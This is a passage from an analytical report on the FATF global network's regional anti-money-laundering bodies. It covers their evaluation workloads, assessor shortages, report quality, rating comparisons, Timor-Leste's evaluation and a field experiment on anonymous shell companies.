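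Help from the IMF is likely to be limited. It has been leading about one evaluation a year worldwide. In 2023 its board was generally open to leading two a year and joining one run by a regional body, starting in the 2028 financial year and only if resources allowed. Some directors thought the existing pace was enough. The global network has more than 200 jurisdictions to evaluate in about seven years, or nearly 30 a year, so a second IMF evaluation would cover roughly 3% of each year's total.

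The APG secretariat offered members four budgets. The first, "lean", paid only for the evaluations and essential programmes. The second added two staff to manage secondees. "Fit for purpose" would also have paid for more help to members preparing for evaluation, and "leading" would have made the APG the strongest of the regional bodies. After consulting members, the secretariat asked the meeting to choose between the two cheapest, and members chose the second.

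That choice is better evidence of members' willingness to pay than any declaration of support. They accepted the cost of being evaluated and left most of the extra preparation to donors. Staffing was a constraint as well as money. The secretariat had a surplus of A$40,152 in 2024–25 because it had not filled all its posts.

The secondment scheme is also small. The secretariat wants three to five secondees a year for seven years, each staying for one year with a possible second. An evaluation takes more than a year, so a secondee who stays for only one year will leave before the end of any evaluation that began when they arrived. The scheme needs two paid staff to run it, so if they do nothing else, the net gain is one to three people.

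The APG's mandate was due to end in 2028, which also makes it harder to plan this far ahead. Members agreed in 2024 to make the mandate open-ended, but several ministers had still not sent the necessary letters by August 2025, and the meeting gave them until the end of the year.

### How many evaluations run at once

The APG's August 2025 timetable spreads its reports over seven years, from 2026 to 2032, one year longer than the FATF's standard round. A member whose report is due at a July meeting must submit its technical compliance material by 31 March of the previous year, so the evaluation takes about 15 months, not counting earlier preparation.

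The workload follows from a simple formula:

evaluations open at once = evaluations started per year × length of each evaluation in years

A body with 21 members, about the size of MENAFATF or ESAAMLG, would have to start three evaluations a year to evaluate every member in seven years. Each evaluation stays open for 15 months, so an average of 3.75 would be open at any time. With only six years, the body would have to start 3.5 a year and would have about 4.4 open.

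The total number of assessors depends on the size of each evaluation team. The table uses an illustrative team of five, but a large financial centre may need more.

| Body | Years allowed | Started per year | Open at once | Assessors at work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example with 21 members | 7 | 3.0 | 3.75 | 19 |
| Example with 21 members | 6 | 3.5 | 4.4 | 22 |
| MONEYVAL, 33 jurisdictions | 7 | 4.7 | 5.9 | 29 |
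| APG, 41 active members | 7 | 5.9 | 7.3 | 37 |
| APG, 41 active members | 8 | 5.1 | 6.4 | 32 |

The extra year reduces the example body's open evaluations by a little over half an evaluation at any one time, a useful but modest saving for a small secretariat. The APG's extension to 2033 saves slightly more, about one open evaluation and five assessors. The APG also shares 12 of its evaluations with the FATF, so its own burden is lighter than it appears in the table.

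Averages understate the workload in the busiest years, however. The APG scheduled three reports for 2026 and seven for 2029, and planned extra plenary meetings at the end of 2028, 2031 and 2032 to get through all its scheduled reports.

The formula also leaves out follow-up. In 2024 MONEYVAL adopted three evaluation reports and follow-up reports on 11 members, and it had five countries in a separate procedure for those making too little progress. On the seven-year assumption, it would have about two of its 12 administrators for each open evaluation, before any of them did follow-up work.

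### The supply of assessors

If every evaluation uses five assessors, each member must lend an average of five over a full round. The example body needs 105 in total (21 × 5), whether the round lasts six years or seven. A longer round only allows the same people to serve more than once.

The APG has set each member a non-binding target for assessors and reviewers. Taiwan's is five assessors and three reviewers, according to 蘇 and colleagues, and 22 Taiwanese officials have trained as assessors. Macao has even more trained people relative to its target.

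Many members cannot supply nearly that many assessors. If Niue lent one member of its financial intelligence unit for an evaluation, it would lose half the unit for weeks at a time. If seven of the 21 members in the example lend nobody, the other 14 must supply an average of 7.5 assessors each. The APG secretariat also expects governments to give their assessors administrative and financial support.

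Outsiders can fill some of the gap. The APG's team for the Maldives had experts from India, Singapore, Canada and the United Kingdom, which is not an APG member. But the FATF also expects its own members to provide assessors, so countries that belong to both the FATF and a regional body have to supply both. The Caribbean, Central African and West African bodies have no FATF members, so they cannot count on a rich member with a large corps of trained officials.

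Training figures overstate the supply of assessors. In July 2025 the APG trained delegates from 19 jurisdictions, according to Regulation Asia's *Asia/Pacific Group on Money Laundering*. But the secretariat found that a large share of the people who took its assessor courses did not want to be assessors and were there to understand the standards, often because their own country's evaluation was coming. It has therefore decided to run more general courses and fewer assessor courses, and to pair new assessors with experienced mentors on follow-up reports. Assessors need good English and, increasingly, some knowledge of crypto-assets and data analysis. MONEYVAL has a related problem, as its members participate very unevenly in evaluations.

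Members can have diplomatic reasons to supply assessors. Taiwan has few opportunities to take part in international organisations, and its delegates recommended that it supply experts regularly, partly to become more visible in the APG. It had previously contributed mostly money, but in the last round it ranked tenth among members for the number of assessors it sent. Taiwan's diplomatic motive suits the APG, though few other members have the same reason to volunteer.

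### Patrons and departures

Political disputes can also affect a body's resources. The Moscow-based EAG still has contact with the rest of the network, although Russia remains suspended from the FATF. The EAG's executive secretary spoke at the APG's August 2025 meeting, on a panel about what the new round would require.

If other EAG members wanted to depend less on Russia, they would need another government to house the secretariat, probably China, India or Kazakhstan, and would have to rebuild much of the staff. Many Western governments would presumably hesitate to send assessors to work with an organisation based in Moscow. The EAG is small, so it can probably manage without them, but fewer outsiders then see its work from the inside.

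GIABA faces a different problem, because Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger formally left its parent organisation, ECOWAS, in January 2025. Leaving ECOWAS does not by itself end their membership of GIABA, which also admits states from outside ECOWAS, such as São Tomé and Príncipe. The usual count of about 17 GIABA members is too high if the three are no longer included, and it may be out of date.

If the three states stay in GIABA, it must evaluate governments that no longer contribute to its parent's budget, though they could agree to pay GIABA directly. If they leave, GIABA will have less work, but they are poor and have active armed groups on their territory, and they would need another body to evaluate them and help them apply the standard on terrorist financing. GABAC, the nearest alternative, has about seven members, so admitting all three would increase its membership by nearly half.

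## Are the regional bodies' evaluations weaker than the FATF's own?

A short-staffed body can still produce a sound evaluation if the rules are clear and outsiders check the work. The regional bodies follow nearly the same rules as the FATF, and outsiders check every evaluation report before publication. Even so, IMF staff concluded in 2023 that reports differed notably in quality from one body to another. The FATF publishes the ratings from all the bodies, but these alone cannot confirm or refute that conclusion because the FATF and the regional bodies evaluate different countries.

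### The steps of an evaluation

The FATF's common procedures set out the core steps of an evaluation, and its procedures for the new round (FATF 2022) keep the same sequence. GIABA's new procedures (GIABA 2026) open with almost the same headings as the FATF's, and ESAAMLG's include a separate section on the network-wide check that follows adoption.

The steps below come from the FATF, with details of the training from the IMF:

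1. Assessors take a one-week course that includes a mock evaluation. There is no formal exam. The trainers rate each participant, and the organisers choose the people they consider ready. Officials from the country due for evaluation can take a two-day course.
2. The country sends in its laws and a description of its institutions. The team reviews them and returns a draft of its technical analysis before it travels. A law counts towards the ratings only if it is in force by the end of the visit.
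3. The team writes a short scoping note on where the risks are higher or lower, and so where it will look harder. Other governments can report how well the country has co-operated with them. The team sends the note to the country and to the reviewers.
4. The team visits the country and meets officials, banks and other businesses. It can usually talk to private firms without an official in the room. It spends a day or two drafting and agreeing ratings, and leaves a written summary of its main findings.
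5. The team sends the country a full draft with preliminary ratings. The country has at least four weeks to comment, and the team then revises the draft.
6. Reviewers read the revised draft. At least one must come from outside the evaluating body, and the assessors have to answer every substantive comment from outside. The team and the country then meet to settle their disagreements.
7. The secretariat sends the report to all members and observers, and to the FATF, at least five weeks before the plenary. They have about two weeks to comment. The plenary debates five to seven key issues, ideally for three or four hours, and adopts the report.
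8. The whole network gets a last chance to object before publication.

Each report contains 51 ratings. A plenary that debates five to seven issues will not discuss most of the ratings, so their accuracy depends on the assessors, the secretariat and the reviewers.

The country also has to show that each part of its system works, and the assessors have no duty to find the evidence themselves. A government with poor records may therefore get a low rating for work that its officials do reasonably well.

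The FATF normally organises joint evaluations and supplies three assessors, while the regional body supplies one or two. The FATF also discusses the report first, and its view is presumed to be final. The regional bodies therefore run few evaluations of FATF members by themselves, which affects comparisons of their ratings with the FATF's.

### How the network can stop a poor report

After a plenary adopts a report, the country has two weeks to confirm that it is accurate or point out typographical errors. The FATF secretariat then sends the report to all FATF members, the regional bodies, the IMF and the World Bank. According to the FATF procedures, this is meant to stop poor assessments from damaging "the FATF brand".

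Anyone who sees a serious problem has two weeks to say so in writing. The concern goes further only if at least two parties raise it, and at least one of them must have taken part in adopting the report. The country under evaluation does not count. The co-chairs of the FATF's working group on evaluations then decide whether the concern looks serious enough for the group to consider, and the group decides whether to send it to the FATF Plenary. The procedures give four examples of a serious problem:

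- The ratings are clearly inappropriate and do not fit the analysis.
- The assessors have seriously misinterpreted the standards, the method or the procedures.
- They have systematically misapplied an important part of the method.
- They have given credit for laws that are not in force.

The FATF Plenary can ask the regional body to reconsider the report or change it. The main sanction is that the body may not publish the report until it and the FATF have resolved the problem. In the meantime, the country's new ratings would presumably stay out of the FATF's public table, so banks and lenders would have only older ratings or none. If the body refuses to make changes, the Plenary considers what else to do. A regional body's ministers cannot delay publication by withholding their approval, because the officials in its plenary have the final say on adoption.

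This check can catch a badly wrong report, but it is less likely to catch one that is slightly too generous throughout, because several ratings can be one grade too high without damaging the credibility of the whole network. The two-party rule also makes it harder to raise an objection. In a region with few outsiders at the plenary, the party that took part in the adoption may have to be a neighbour of the assessed country, and a neighbour has to live with the consequences of objecting.

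Follow-up reports get less scrutiny. When a country asks for higher technical compliance ratings after passing new laws, the report skips the network-wide check if nobody objects before or during the plenary. This saves time on minor upgrades, but it relies on somebody noticing any mistake by then.

Regional bodies also have some freedom to decide what follows a bad rating. Under the FATF's rule, a country is placed under closer follow-up if it is rated "low" or "moderate" on seven or more of the 11 outcomes, or "low" on four or more. A regional body should aim for the same threshold but may decide what level of effectiveness is reasonable. Two countries with identical ratings could therefore face different pressure.

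### The IMF's findings from 2006 to 2023

In 2002 and 2003, after the dispute over the blacklist, the IMF and the World Bank ran a 12-month trial of a common evaluation method with the FATF and the regional bodies. The two institutions' boards then wanted to know whether they could rely on the other bodies' reports.

The IMF and World Bank's *Anti-Money Laundering and Combating the Financing of Terrorism* (2005) describes a plan to answer this question, in which a panel of experts would analyse a sample of reports from the trial and discuss them with the bodies concerned. According to an IMF account of the trial, there were 41 reports to choose from: 33 by the IMF and the World Bank, three by the FATF and five by the regional bodies. Even if the panel read all five regional reports, they would be too few to rank the regional bodies reliably.

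The IMF published the results in a later paper with the same main title, *Anti-Money Laundering and Combating the Financing of Terrorism* (2006). Quality and consistency varied greatly, both between the evaluating bodies and between reports by the same body. A large majority of reports were of high or medium quality on the key components of an assessment, but the ratings were more problematic.

That last finding matters because the ratings are the part of a report that people outside the field use. Two teams can find the same weakness in two countries' bank supervision and describe it equally well, yet one may rate it minor and the other serious. A reader who studies both reports can see that the weakness is the same, but a bank that looks only at the ratings will think one country is safer.

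Variation within bodies also makes it harder to judge whether regional evaluations are weaker. If one FATF report is much better than another, the FATF's own reports do not provide a fixed standard for comparison. The reforms that followed the review applied to every body and included common documents, stronger peer reviews and more training for assessors.

Little independent research has compared the bodies with one another. The Center on Law and Globalization studied third-round evaluations, with the IMF's consent, for *Global Surveillance of Dirty Money* (2014). Its researchers interviewed IMF and FATF staff, examined four assessments closely and visited three countries. They found that assessors and governments took the evaluations seriously and that the IMF had contributed significantly to improving the standard. But all four assessments were the IMF's, so the study could not show how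 regional bodies' reports compared.

The fourth round introduced the 11 effectiveness outcomes, which made evaluations harder to do well. According to the *2018 Review of the Fund's AML/CFT Strategy* (anti-money laundering and combating the financing of terrorism), the IMF's directors agreed that the new method had made assessments more complex and more expensive than expected. The IMF was also relying more on reports by the FATF and the regional bodies for its own work, so their quality mattered more to it.

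In a 2023 review, IMF staff said that fewer reports had significant problems and that the drafts they reviewed had improved by the time a plenary adopted them. Some plenaries had still adopted reports while concerns remained, as FATF members also acknowledged. Effectiveness was the weakest area. In background papers to the review, the IMF also said that reports from some bodies had varied notably in quality, although many of these bodies had made significant progress.

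The staff were well placed to judge. By September 2023 they had served as designated outside reviewers on 32 evaluations, roughly a fifth of the 160 the network had published in the round. They had also commented on 40 reports before or after plenaries.

The IMF's findings still call for some caution, because the IMF does the same job as the bodies it was judging and its staff used the findings to support a request for more resources. The staff did not say how many reports were poor in any year or which bodies were weaker. The reported improvement is plausible, since the checks became stricter, but nobody outside the network can measure it. The IMF probably left out these details to be tactful, since it works with all these bodies, but the omission makes the finding less useful to anyone deciding which reports to trust.

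### What the ratings show

The FATF's *Consolidated assessment ratings* collects the results of all published evaluations. It has separate tables for the 2013 and 2022 methods, and pooling them would be a mistake. The FATF moved to the newer method in 2024, but the regional bodies switch only as they finish the previous round.

FATF (2025) lists ratings under the 2013 method up to January 2025 and the body that made each evaluation. The table below covers the first 30 jurisdictions in alphabetical order, from Albania to Cape Verde. A "good" outcome is one rated "high" or "substantial". Follow-up changes only the technical ratings, so the effectiveness ratings date from the original evaluation, in some cases from 2015 or 2016.

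| Evaluating body | Jurisdictions | Average number of good outcomes, out of 11 | Lowest and highest | Share of outcomes rated "low" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FATF, alone or jointly | 7 | 3.3 | 1 to 5 | 5% |
| MONEYVAL | 5 | 2.8 | 0 to 6 | 18% |
| CFATF | 5 | 2.6 | 0 to 7 | 36% |
| APG | 4 | 2.3 | 0 to 5 | 48% |
| GIABA | 3 | 0 | 0 | 94% |
| ESAAMLG | 2 | 0 | 0 | 77% |
| Other regional bodies (one each) | 4 | 2.0 | 0 to 5 | 41% |

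The regional bodies gave much lower ratings overall. They rated 46% of outcomes "low" across their 23 evaluations, while the FATF rated 5% "low" across its seven. This gap does not by itself show that the regional bodies were stricter, because it may reflect differences between the countries evaluated.

Individual results varied more than the averages. The three best sets of ratings among the 30 all came from regional bodies working without the FATF: Bermuda had seven good outcomes, and Armenia and Aruba had six each. Austria, which the FATF evaluated, had three. The CFATF gave Bermuda seven and Barbados none, so the gap within one regional body was larger than the gap between any two averages in the table.

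The column that names the evaluating body can also mislead. The FATF lists the CFATF as the evaluator of the British Virgin Islands, but IMF staff led that assessment. A comparison that relied on the column would attribute the IMF's severity or leniency to the CFATF.

### Why low ratings do not show strict assessment

A body's average rating reflects both the countries it evaluates and how it judges them. Treating the grades as numbers, which is a simplification, the relationship is roughly:

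average rating = average performance of the countries + generosity of the body + chance

The ratings table doesn't separate a country's performance from its assessor's strictness. Benin and Cape Verde, which were rated "low" on all 11 outcomes, would probably have done badly under any assessor, because they have fewer supervisors and investigators than Belgium. GIABA, which assessed them, might still be generous or harsh in general, but it wasn't generous to these two countries, since "low" is the lowest grade.

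A similar problem affected the IMF and World Bank's early figures. The share of Recommendations rated compliant or largely compliant fell from 62% in the trial's assessments to 45% under the revised standard. But low-income countries made up 5 of the 41 countries assessed in the trial and 6 of the 18 assessed under the revised standard, so some fall was likely even if nothing else had changed. The percentages alone do not show how much of the fall came from this change in the mix of countries. The staff's analysis tried to allow for it, and they attributed most of the fall to the tougher standard and more precise method.

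Statistical adjustment would help only partly. A researcher could compare countries with similar incomes and financial sectors, but two similar economies can have very different courts and police. If courts and police differ by region, the researcher would still attribute some of that difference to the evaluating bodies.

In a better design, the FATF would give a team of its own assessors the complete file from a regional evaluation, without the draft ratings, and ask them to rate the country. Both teams would then have rated the same country from the same evidence, so any difference between their ratings would come from differences in strictness or from chance.

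The number of files needed depends on how far teams normally disagree. Suppose the difference between two teams' counts of good outcomes varies with a standard deviation of two. For an 80% chance of detecting a real average gap at the usual 5% significance level, the standard formula is:

number of files = ((1.96 + 0.84) × standard deviation ÷ gap)²

Detecting an average gap of one outcome between the FATF and the regional bodies as a group would take about 32 files, roughly a year's output for the whole network. Detecting a gap of two outcomes for a single body would take about eight files, which is manageable for the larger bodies but would require a file from every GABAC member.

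In this design, assessors would read a file instead of visiting a country, so it would miss differences in how well teams gather evidence. Every trainee on the assessor courses already completes a mock evaluation. If all the courses used the same mock country, the network could compare the grades by region at almost no extra cost. The results would show how individuals grade before any plenary bargaining. To study the bargaining as well, the bodies could publish how many ratings changed between the first draft and adoption, and in which direction.

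### Possible causes of poor reports

There are four common explanations for poor reports, and the evidence for them varies a great deal.

The shortage of secretariat staff and willing assessors is well documented. The FATF considers two or three secretariat staff optimal for most evaluations, a level that MONEYVAL would barely reach even without its follow-up work. These shortages could plausibly lower the quality of evaluations. The IMF says that technical compliance took up more of assessors' time than expected, which probably left less for effectiveness, where the IMF found the most problems. But nobody has published data showing that the bodies with the fewest staff produce the worst reports.

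The FATF's procedures add at least three to four weeks to an evaluation that needs translation. The extra time has to come at the beginning, because the stages after the visit cannot be shortened. Bodies also consider language when they choose a team. How often translation leads to wrong ratings is unknown. An assessor may miss a loophole in a law and rate a country too high, or may rate it too low because the files that document its good work are hard to follow. The second error seems more likely when the country has to prove its own case.

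Neighbours might also be lenient. A delegate whose own country is next for evaluation has a reason to accept a generous rating. The IMF observed that some plenaries adopted reports despite remaining concerns, which is consistent with leniency, but a plenary could also do so because it was short of time or did not understand the objection. FATF members evaluate one another too, so the incentive is not unique to the regional bodies. GIABA found no good outcomes in any of the three members in the table, which is little sign of leniency, though it may have been more lenient with others.

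The IMF pointed to confusion about the risk-based approach, under which a country should concentrate its effort where the danger of money laundering or terrorist financing is greatest and can do less where it is small. An assessor therefore has to judge whether the country has understood its risks and responded sensibly to them, which is much harder than checking whether a law contains the required clause. According to the IMF, many countries are still at an early stage of building risk-based systems, and officials do not widely understand the approach or interpret it consistently. Those officials become assessors and plenary delegates, so their confusion affects the reports.

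This last explanation has the best support because it comes from people who reviewed the drafts, although they published no figures. It suggests that adding assessors would not be enough if they shared the same misunderstanding. The new round will test this because it puts even more weight on each country's main risks.

### What mentoring costs

One remedy is to add experienced people to a regional body's evaluation team. In 2020 the IMF's board agreed to let IMF staff join evaluations led by other bodies, and the first they joined was the APG's evaluation of Papua New Guinea. The pandemic delayed its start until 2023.

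The board had expected this kind of work to take about half a full-time post on average. According to the IMF, it took more, because the staff also had to mentor the people running the evaluation and provide structural support to the APG. The FATF had the same experience when it mentored other bodies. Papua New Guinea may have been an unusually demanding case, and it is hard to generalise from one evaluation. But the APG can call on more FATF members than any other regional body, and a body with no FATF members, such as GABAC, might need more help.

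Mentoring every regional evaluation would take many staff, even at the planned rate. About 167 of the network's 205 jurisdictions are not FATF member countries. If the regional bodies evaluated them over seven years, they would start about 24 evaluations a year and, at half a post each, need the equivalent of 12 full-time mentors. That is two-thirds of the size of MONEYVAL's secretariat at the end of 2024. The IMF could supply only a small share of these mentors, and it says the World Bank has reduced its contribution to evaluations for lack of resources. Most of the mentors would have to come from FATF members.

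## What happens when a state adopts the standard but cannot run it?

Better assessors would give a government a more accurate list of its weaknesses, but the government would still have to fix them. States with few investigators usually start by changing their laws, so their technical ratings rise, but the number of cases may hardly change.

### How far results lag behind laws

The FATF's ratings as of January 2025 show the size of the gap between adopting the standard and running it. The table groups the same 30 jurisdictions as before, from Albania to Cape Verde, by region. A good rating is "compliant" or "largely compliant" for a Recommendation, and "high" or "substantial" for an outcome.

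| Region | Jurisdictions | Recommendations with good ratings | Outcomes with good ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caribbean and Bermuda | 5 | 89% | 24% |
| Europe and the Caucasus | 8 | 87% | 30% |
| Asia and the Pacific | 5 | 83% | 25% |
| Rest of the Americas | 4 | 74% | 20% |
| Middle East and North Africa | 2 | 63% | 23% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 6 | 61% | 0% |
| All | 30 | 78% | 20% |

Of the 30 jurisdictions, 28 had good ratings on at least half of the Recommendations, but only Armenia, Aruba and Bermuda had good ratings on at least half of the outcomes. Each regional row covers only a few places, but none of the 66 outcome ratings for the six African states (Angola, Benin, Botswana, Burkina Faso, Cameroon and Cape Verde) was good, and 57 were "low".

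Rich countries also have a gap between adopting the standard and running it. Australia, Austria, Belgium and Canada each had good ratings on at least 30 Recommendations but on only three to five outcomes. But nearly all their other outcomes were rated "moderate", and only three of the 44 outcome ratings across the four countries were "low".

Since follow-up changes only the technical ratings, the table somewhat exaggerates the gap. Botswana had good ratings on two Recommendations in 2017 and on 32 by January 2023, but its effectiveness ratings still date from 2017. Bhutan similarly went from 14 to 32.

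For 11 of the 30 jurisdictions, all the ratings come from a single evaluation. These 11 jurisdictions had good ratings on 70% of Recommendations and 21% of outcomes, so timing explains only a small part of the gap between the two. The British Virgin Islands had good ratings on 36 Recommendations and no outcomes in the same report.

### Why a good law can produce no cases

Benin is rated "low" on 11 outcomes, yet it has the top grade on three Recommendations that cover its financial intelligence unit and the duties and powers of its investigators. Both sets of ratings can be right if those offices have all the powers they need but too few staff.

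Suppose, for illustration, that banks send 200 suspicious transaction reports a year and the financial intelligence unit has time to analyse 50. Ten of those look like crime, so the unit passes them to the police, whose one trained financial investigator can take two cases a year. Both cases need bank records from abroad, and only one foreign government answers. That leaves one case for the prosecutor, who may charge the underlying theft instead of money laundering because it is easier to prove.

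If a state doubled its number of analysts, they would produce 20 files, but the investigator would still handle only two cases. Extra help therefore does little unless it goes to the stage with the least capacity, which technical compliance ratings do not identify.

Pressure from abroad can make the problem worse. A 2022 report by the UN's Office of the Special Adviser on Africa, cited by U4, found that threats of sanctions led some countries to rush through legislation that they later backed away from applying because they lacked political will, money and technical knowledge. The follow-up rules probably encourage this, because countries get credit for a new law years before they get credit for a better-trained police force.

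### Timor-Leste

Timor-Leste shares an island with Indonesia and became independent in 2002. In 2023 it had 1.38 million people and a non-oil economy of US$1.8 billion, according to the IMF. It joined the APG in July 2008, and its government made money laundering a crime in 2009.

The Asia/Pacific Group on Money Laundering adopted its first evaluation of Timor-Leste in July 2012. The government followed the evaluation's recommendations by creating a financial intelligence unit by decree-law in June 2014, and the unit's first director took office that September, according to the Banco Central de Timor-Leste.

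The APG began preparing Timor-Leste's second evaluation in October 2022 with a three-day visit to Dili, the capital. It returned for three days in August 2023, according to the Central Bank of Timor-Leste's *Annual Report 2024*. A team of ten made the full visit from 18 to 28 September 2023, according to the government's announcement, *APG avalia compromisso de Timor-Leste na adesão aos padrões internacionais* (2023). The APG adopted the evaluation report a year later in Abu Dhabi, and FATF's *Timor Leste* gives its publication date as 18 December 2024.

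KnowYourCountry, a commercial source of country-risk information, reports that Timor-Leste was rated compliant on one Recommendation and largely compliant on 21, with no outcome rated "high" or "substantial". The 22 good ratings cover 55% of the Recommendations, below the 61% average for the six African countries in the table.

Those ratings probably qualified Timor-Leste for referral to the FATF. It had at most 18 low technical grades, at least two short of the first threshold for referral. But all 11 of its outcomes were rated "low" or "moderate", so under another test it needed only two "low" ratings to qualify. Bhutan had nine and Cambodia seven. Even so, KnowYourCountry does not show Timor-Leste on the grey list. The old US$5 billion threshold for priority was nearly three times its non-oil economy, and as a least developed country it also benefits from the 2024 criteria. It therefore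 faces less of the pressure that makes other governments hurry.

Staff numbers for the financial intelligence unit and the supervisors are hard to find, but the central bank's range of duties suggests that its staff are stretched thin. The financial intelligence unit is legally independent and reports directly to the bank's governor. The supervision department covers banks, insurers and payment firms. In 2024 the bank also drafted three financial laws, ran money lessons in 144 primary schools and managed an oil fund of US$18.3 billion.

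Commercial banks handled about 183,000 transfers into and out of the country in 2024, or 500 a day. The transfers were worth US$2.7 billion, about one and a half times the non-oil economy. Most were presumably wages, remittances and payments for imports, and the unit and the supervisors have to watch for the few that were not.

The shortage of cases also begins before any financial investigation. Timor-Leste convicted no human traffickers for the third year running, according to the US State Department's *2025 Trafficking in Persons Report* (2025). Two police units shared responsibility for trafficking investigations without clear guidance on working together. A gap in the anti-corruption commission's leadership delayed corruption cases until a new commissioner took office in July 2024.

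### The planning visit of June 2025

The APG sent a delegation to Dili from 10 to 12 June 2025 to help the government decide what to fix first. According to the APG, the delegation included officials from its secretariat, the UN Office on Drugs and Crime and the Portuguese criminal police. A New Zealand-funded programme supported the secretariat's participation. More than 25 Timorese officials spent two and a half days on the report's main findings.

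Every member of Timor-Leste's national commission against money laundering attended a planning workshop or sent a representative, according to Tatoli's *Timor-Leste Advances Anti-Money Laundering Efforts Through Strategic Implementation Planning Workshop* (2025). The minister of justice, who co-chairs the commission, opened the workshop.

The visit was well designed. It brought the agencies together and made co-operation between them one of its main themes. The delegation also briefed diplomats from Australia, Malaysia, New Zealand, the Philippines, Portugal and the United States, as well as the Asian Development Bank, so that possible donors heard the same priorities as the government.

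But it came 21 months after the assessors' visit and nine months after the APG adopted the report. It produced a plan, and the APG promised to look for ways to speed up technical assistance. Whether such help leaves lasting capacity depends on how donors deliver it. Timor-Leste will have to find the extra investigators and supervisors from a small pool of qualified people whom other ministries also want.

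### Asking for an anonymous company

Evaluation ratings are officials' judgments of other officials. Three political scientists, Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman, wanted to see what firms do. Sharman explained in Global Anticorruption Blog's *Global Shell Games* (2014) that they were frustrated by how poorly the rules' effectiveness was measured. They studied the rule on shell companies, which have no real business but can own assets and hold bank accounts. The FATF standards require that authorities be able to trace each shell company to its real owner, which is very difficult unless the firm that sets it up checks the customer's identity.

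Findley, Nielson and Sharman sent more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 firms in 182 countries. Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022), in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, describe the method and analyse 7,146 of the approaches, from 2010–11:

1. The team found the firms through internet searches for every country, because many governments keep no list of them.
2. It invented 21 consultants from different countries and wrote to the firms in their names. Each wanted a company to limit liability, reduce tax and keep his affairs confidential.
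3. The emails asked for the price and the identity documents required. The team randomly varied the customer's nationality and some of the wording to make him look more or less risky.
4. It sent a reminder after about a week without a reply, and a direct question if the firm had not mentioned documents. It approached each firm twice, at least three months apart.
5. It counted a firm as compliant if it wanted a certified copy of photo identification, and as partly compliant if an ordinary copy was enough. A firm that would sell a company without any identification was non-compliant.

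The firms asked for no identification in 22% of their replies. EGAP's *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies* also reports that they failed to demand proper identification in 48% of replies. This figure is higher because it includes replies from firms that would accept an uncertified copy.

The United States accounted for 2,996 of the emails, and it distorts the global average. The table separates it from the rest of the world.

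| Result | United States | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 78% | 49% |
| Refusal | 11% | 10% |
| Offer that required identification | 2% | 33% |
| Offer with no identification required | 9% | 8% |

An email to an American firm was about as likely to produce an offer of an anonymous company as an email to a firm elsewhere, mostly because so few American firms replied. But among the firms willing to sell a company, 82% of those in the United States asked for no identification, compared with 20% elsewhere.

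A customer would have had to approach about 10 firms in the rich countries of the OECD to find one that broke the rule, 12 in developing countries and more than 25 in offshore centres. This measure counts an unanswered email as compliance, so countries whose firms ignore foreigners look more compliant than they are. But the team's summary, *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (AJPS, 2014), also found that firms in tax havens obeyed the rules significantly more often than those in OECD countries.

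Firms were supposed to check suspicious customers more carefully, but there was little sign that they did. When there were hints of terrorism, fewer firms offered anonymity, but fewer also replied and asked for proper documents.

The team repeated the test in 2020–21 with more than 5,400 emails about shell companies. The share of emails that drew an offer of an anonymous company rose from 8.7% to 10%, and the share that drew a demand for certified identification fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. The two rounds used different pools of firms, so this is only weak evidence that compliance declined. But the results show no clear improvement over a decade in which many governments tightened their laws.

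Findley, Gullo and colleagues also compared the first round with a database of laws in 61 jurisdictions. Firms tended to check their customers in places that had stricter laws in 2010, a link they call relatively strong. The r² was 0.17, so differences in the laws accounted for about 17% of the variation in the firms' behaviour. That looks rather weak for laws that are supposed to determine the behaviour.

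Rules can change behaviour in other settings. A 2019 study cited by the IMF found that greater tax transparency between governments reduced foreigners' deposits in offshore centres by 24% between 2008 and 2019. In that system, banks can routinely send account data to tax offices, whereas the shell-company rule relies on thousands of small firms to question their customers.

The experiment suggests that money and skilled officials do not guarantee that anyone applies a rule, even in rich states. Its lesson for poor states is more mixed. Firms in offshore centres, which are mostly small, did best, but company formation is an important business for many of these centres, and the FATF had pressed them hard to regulate it. A small government can probably enforce one narrow rule on an industry it cares about. Timor-Leste has to enforce the whole standard, and the experiment did not test whether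 police anywhere could investigate money laundering.

### What the standard costs a weak state

The clearest burden is on officials' time. The three visits for Timor-Leste's evaluation and the planning visit took 20 days, not counting the work of gathering laws, statistics and case files. A large finance ministry can assign a team to this, but in a small one the officials who answer the assessors probably also supervise banks or prepare prosecutions. U4 also reports the argument that these controls are expensive for any business that handles money, and that some businesses cannot afford them.

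Correspondent banks, usually large foreign ones, may also withdraw. Small countries' banks depend on them to carry payments abroad. A correspondent has to check each client bank, and much of the cost is the same no matter how much business the client brings. Suppose the checks cost US$100,000 a year and the correspondent earns 0.1% on payments. It needs US$100 million in payments a year to cover the checks, or US$200 million if a poor evaluation of the country doubles their cost.

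Timorese commercial banks sent US$821 million abroad through SWIFT in 2024. Several banks shared that total, so some could plausibly fall below such a line. Correspondent banks leave partly because of the FATF, but also because they fear fines at home or see little profit. The closures in Vanuatu showed that they may leave before a government finishes its reforms.

A children's savings account in Timor-Leste shows how people without papers lose access less visibly. The account has no fees and requires a deposit of only one dollar. At the end of 2024, its 26,663 holders had a total of US$14.6 million, or about US$550 each. To open one, a family needs the child's birth certificate and the parents' identity cards. This requirement would be easy to meet in a country with complete records, but an unregistered child cannot meet it, even though a launderer would have little use for the account.

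Recommendation 8, on non-profit organisations, is meant to stop terrorists from using charities to raise or move money. In the January 2025 ratings, 21 of the 30 jurisdictions had one of the two lower grades on it. The grade alone does not show whether a government did too little or imposed heavy rules on every charity. A state that cannot tell which few charities are at risk may regulate all of them, and a government that dislikes its critics may use the recommendation as a pretext for doing so.

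The FATF has acknowledged these harms and in 2021 began a project on the unintended consequences of its standards. The size of the harms in any one country is much less clear.

### Relief for states that cannot assess their risks

The FATF's main response is its risk-based approach, which lets countries allow simplified measures where the risk is lower, such as fewer identity checks for a basic account. Countries can also exempt some activities entirely if they can show that the risk is low.

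The FATF has made this more explicit. In 2023 it revised Recommendation 8 to call for focused and proportionate measures for charities at risk. In February 2025 it changed Recommendation 1, on assessing risk, so that countries should encourage simplified measures as well as allow them. Supervisors should also take account of the precautions banks already use, to discourage excessive checks. The FATF published new guidance on financial inclusion that June.

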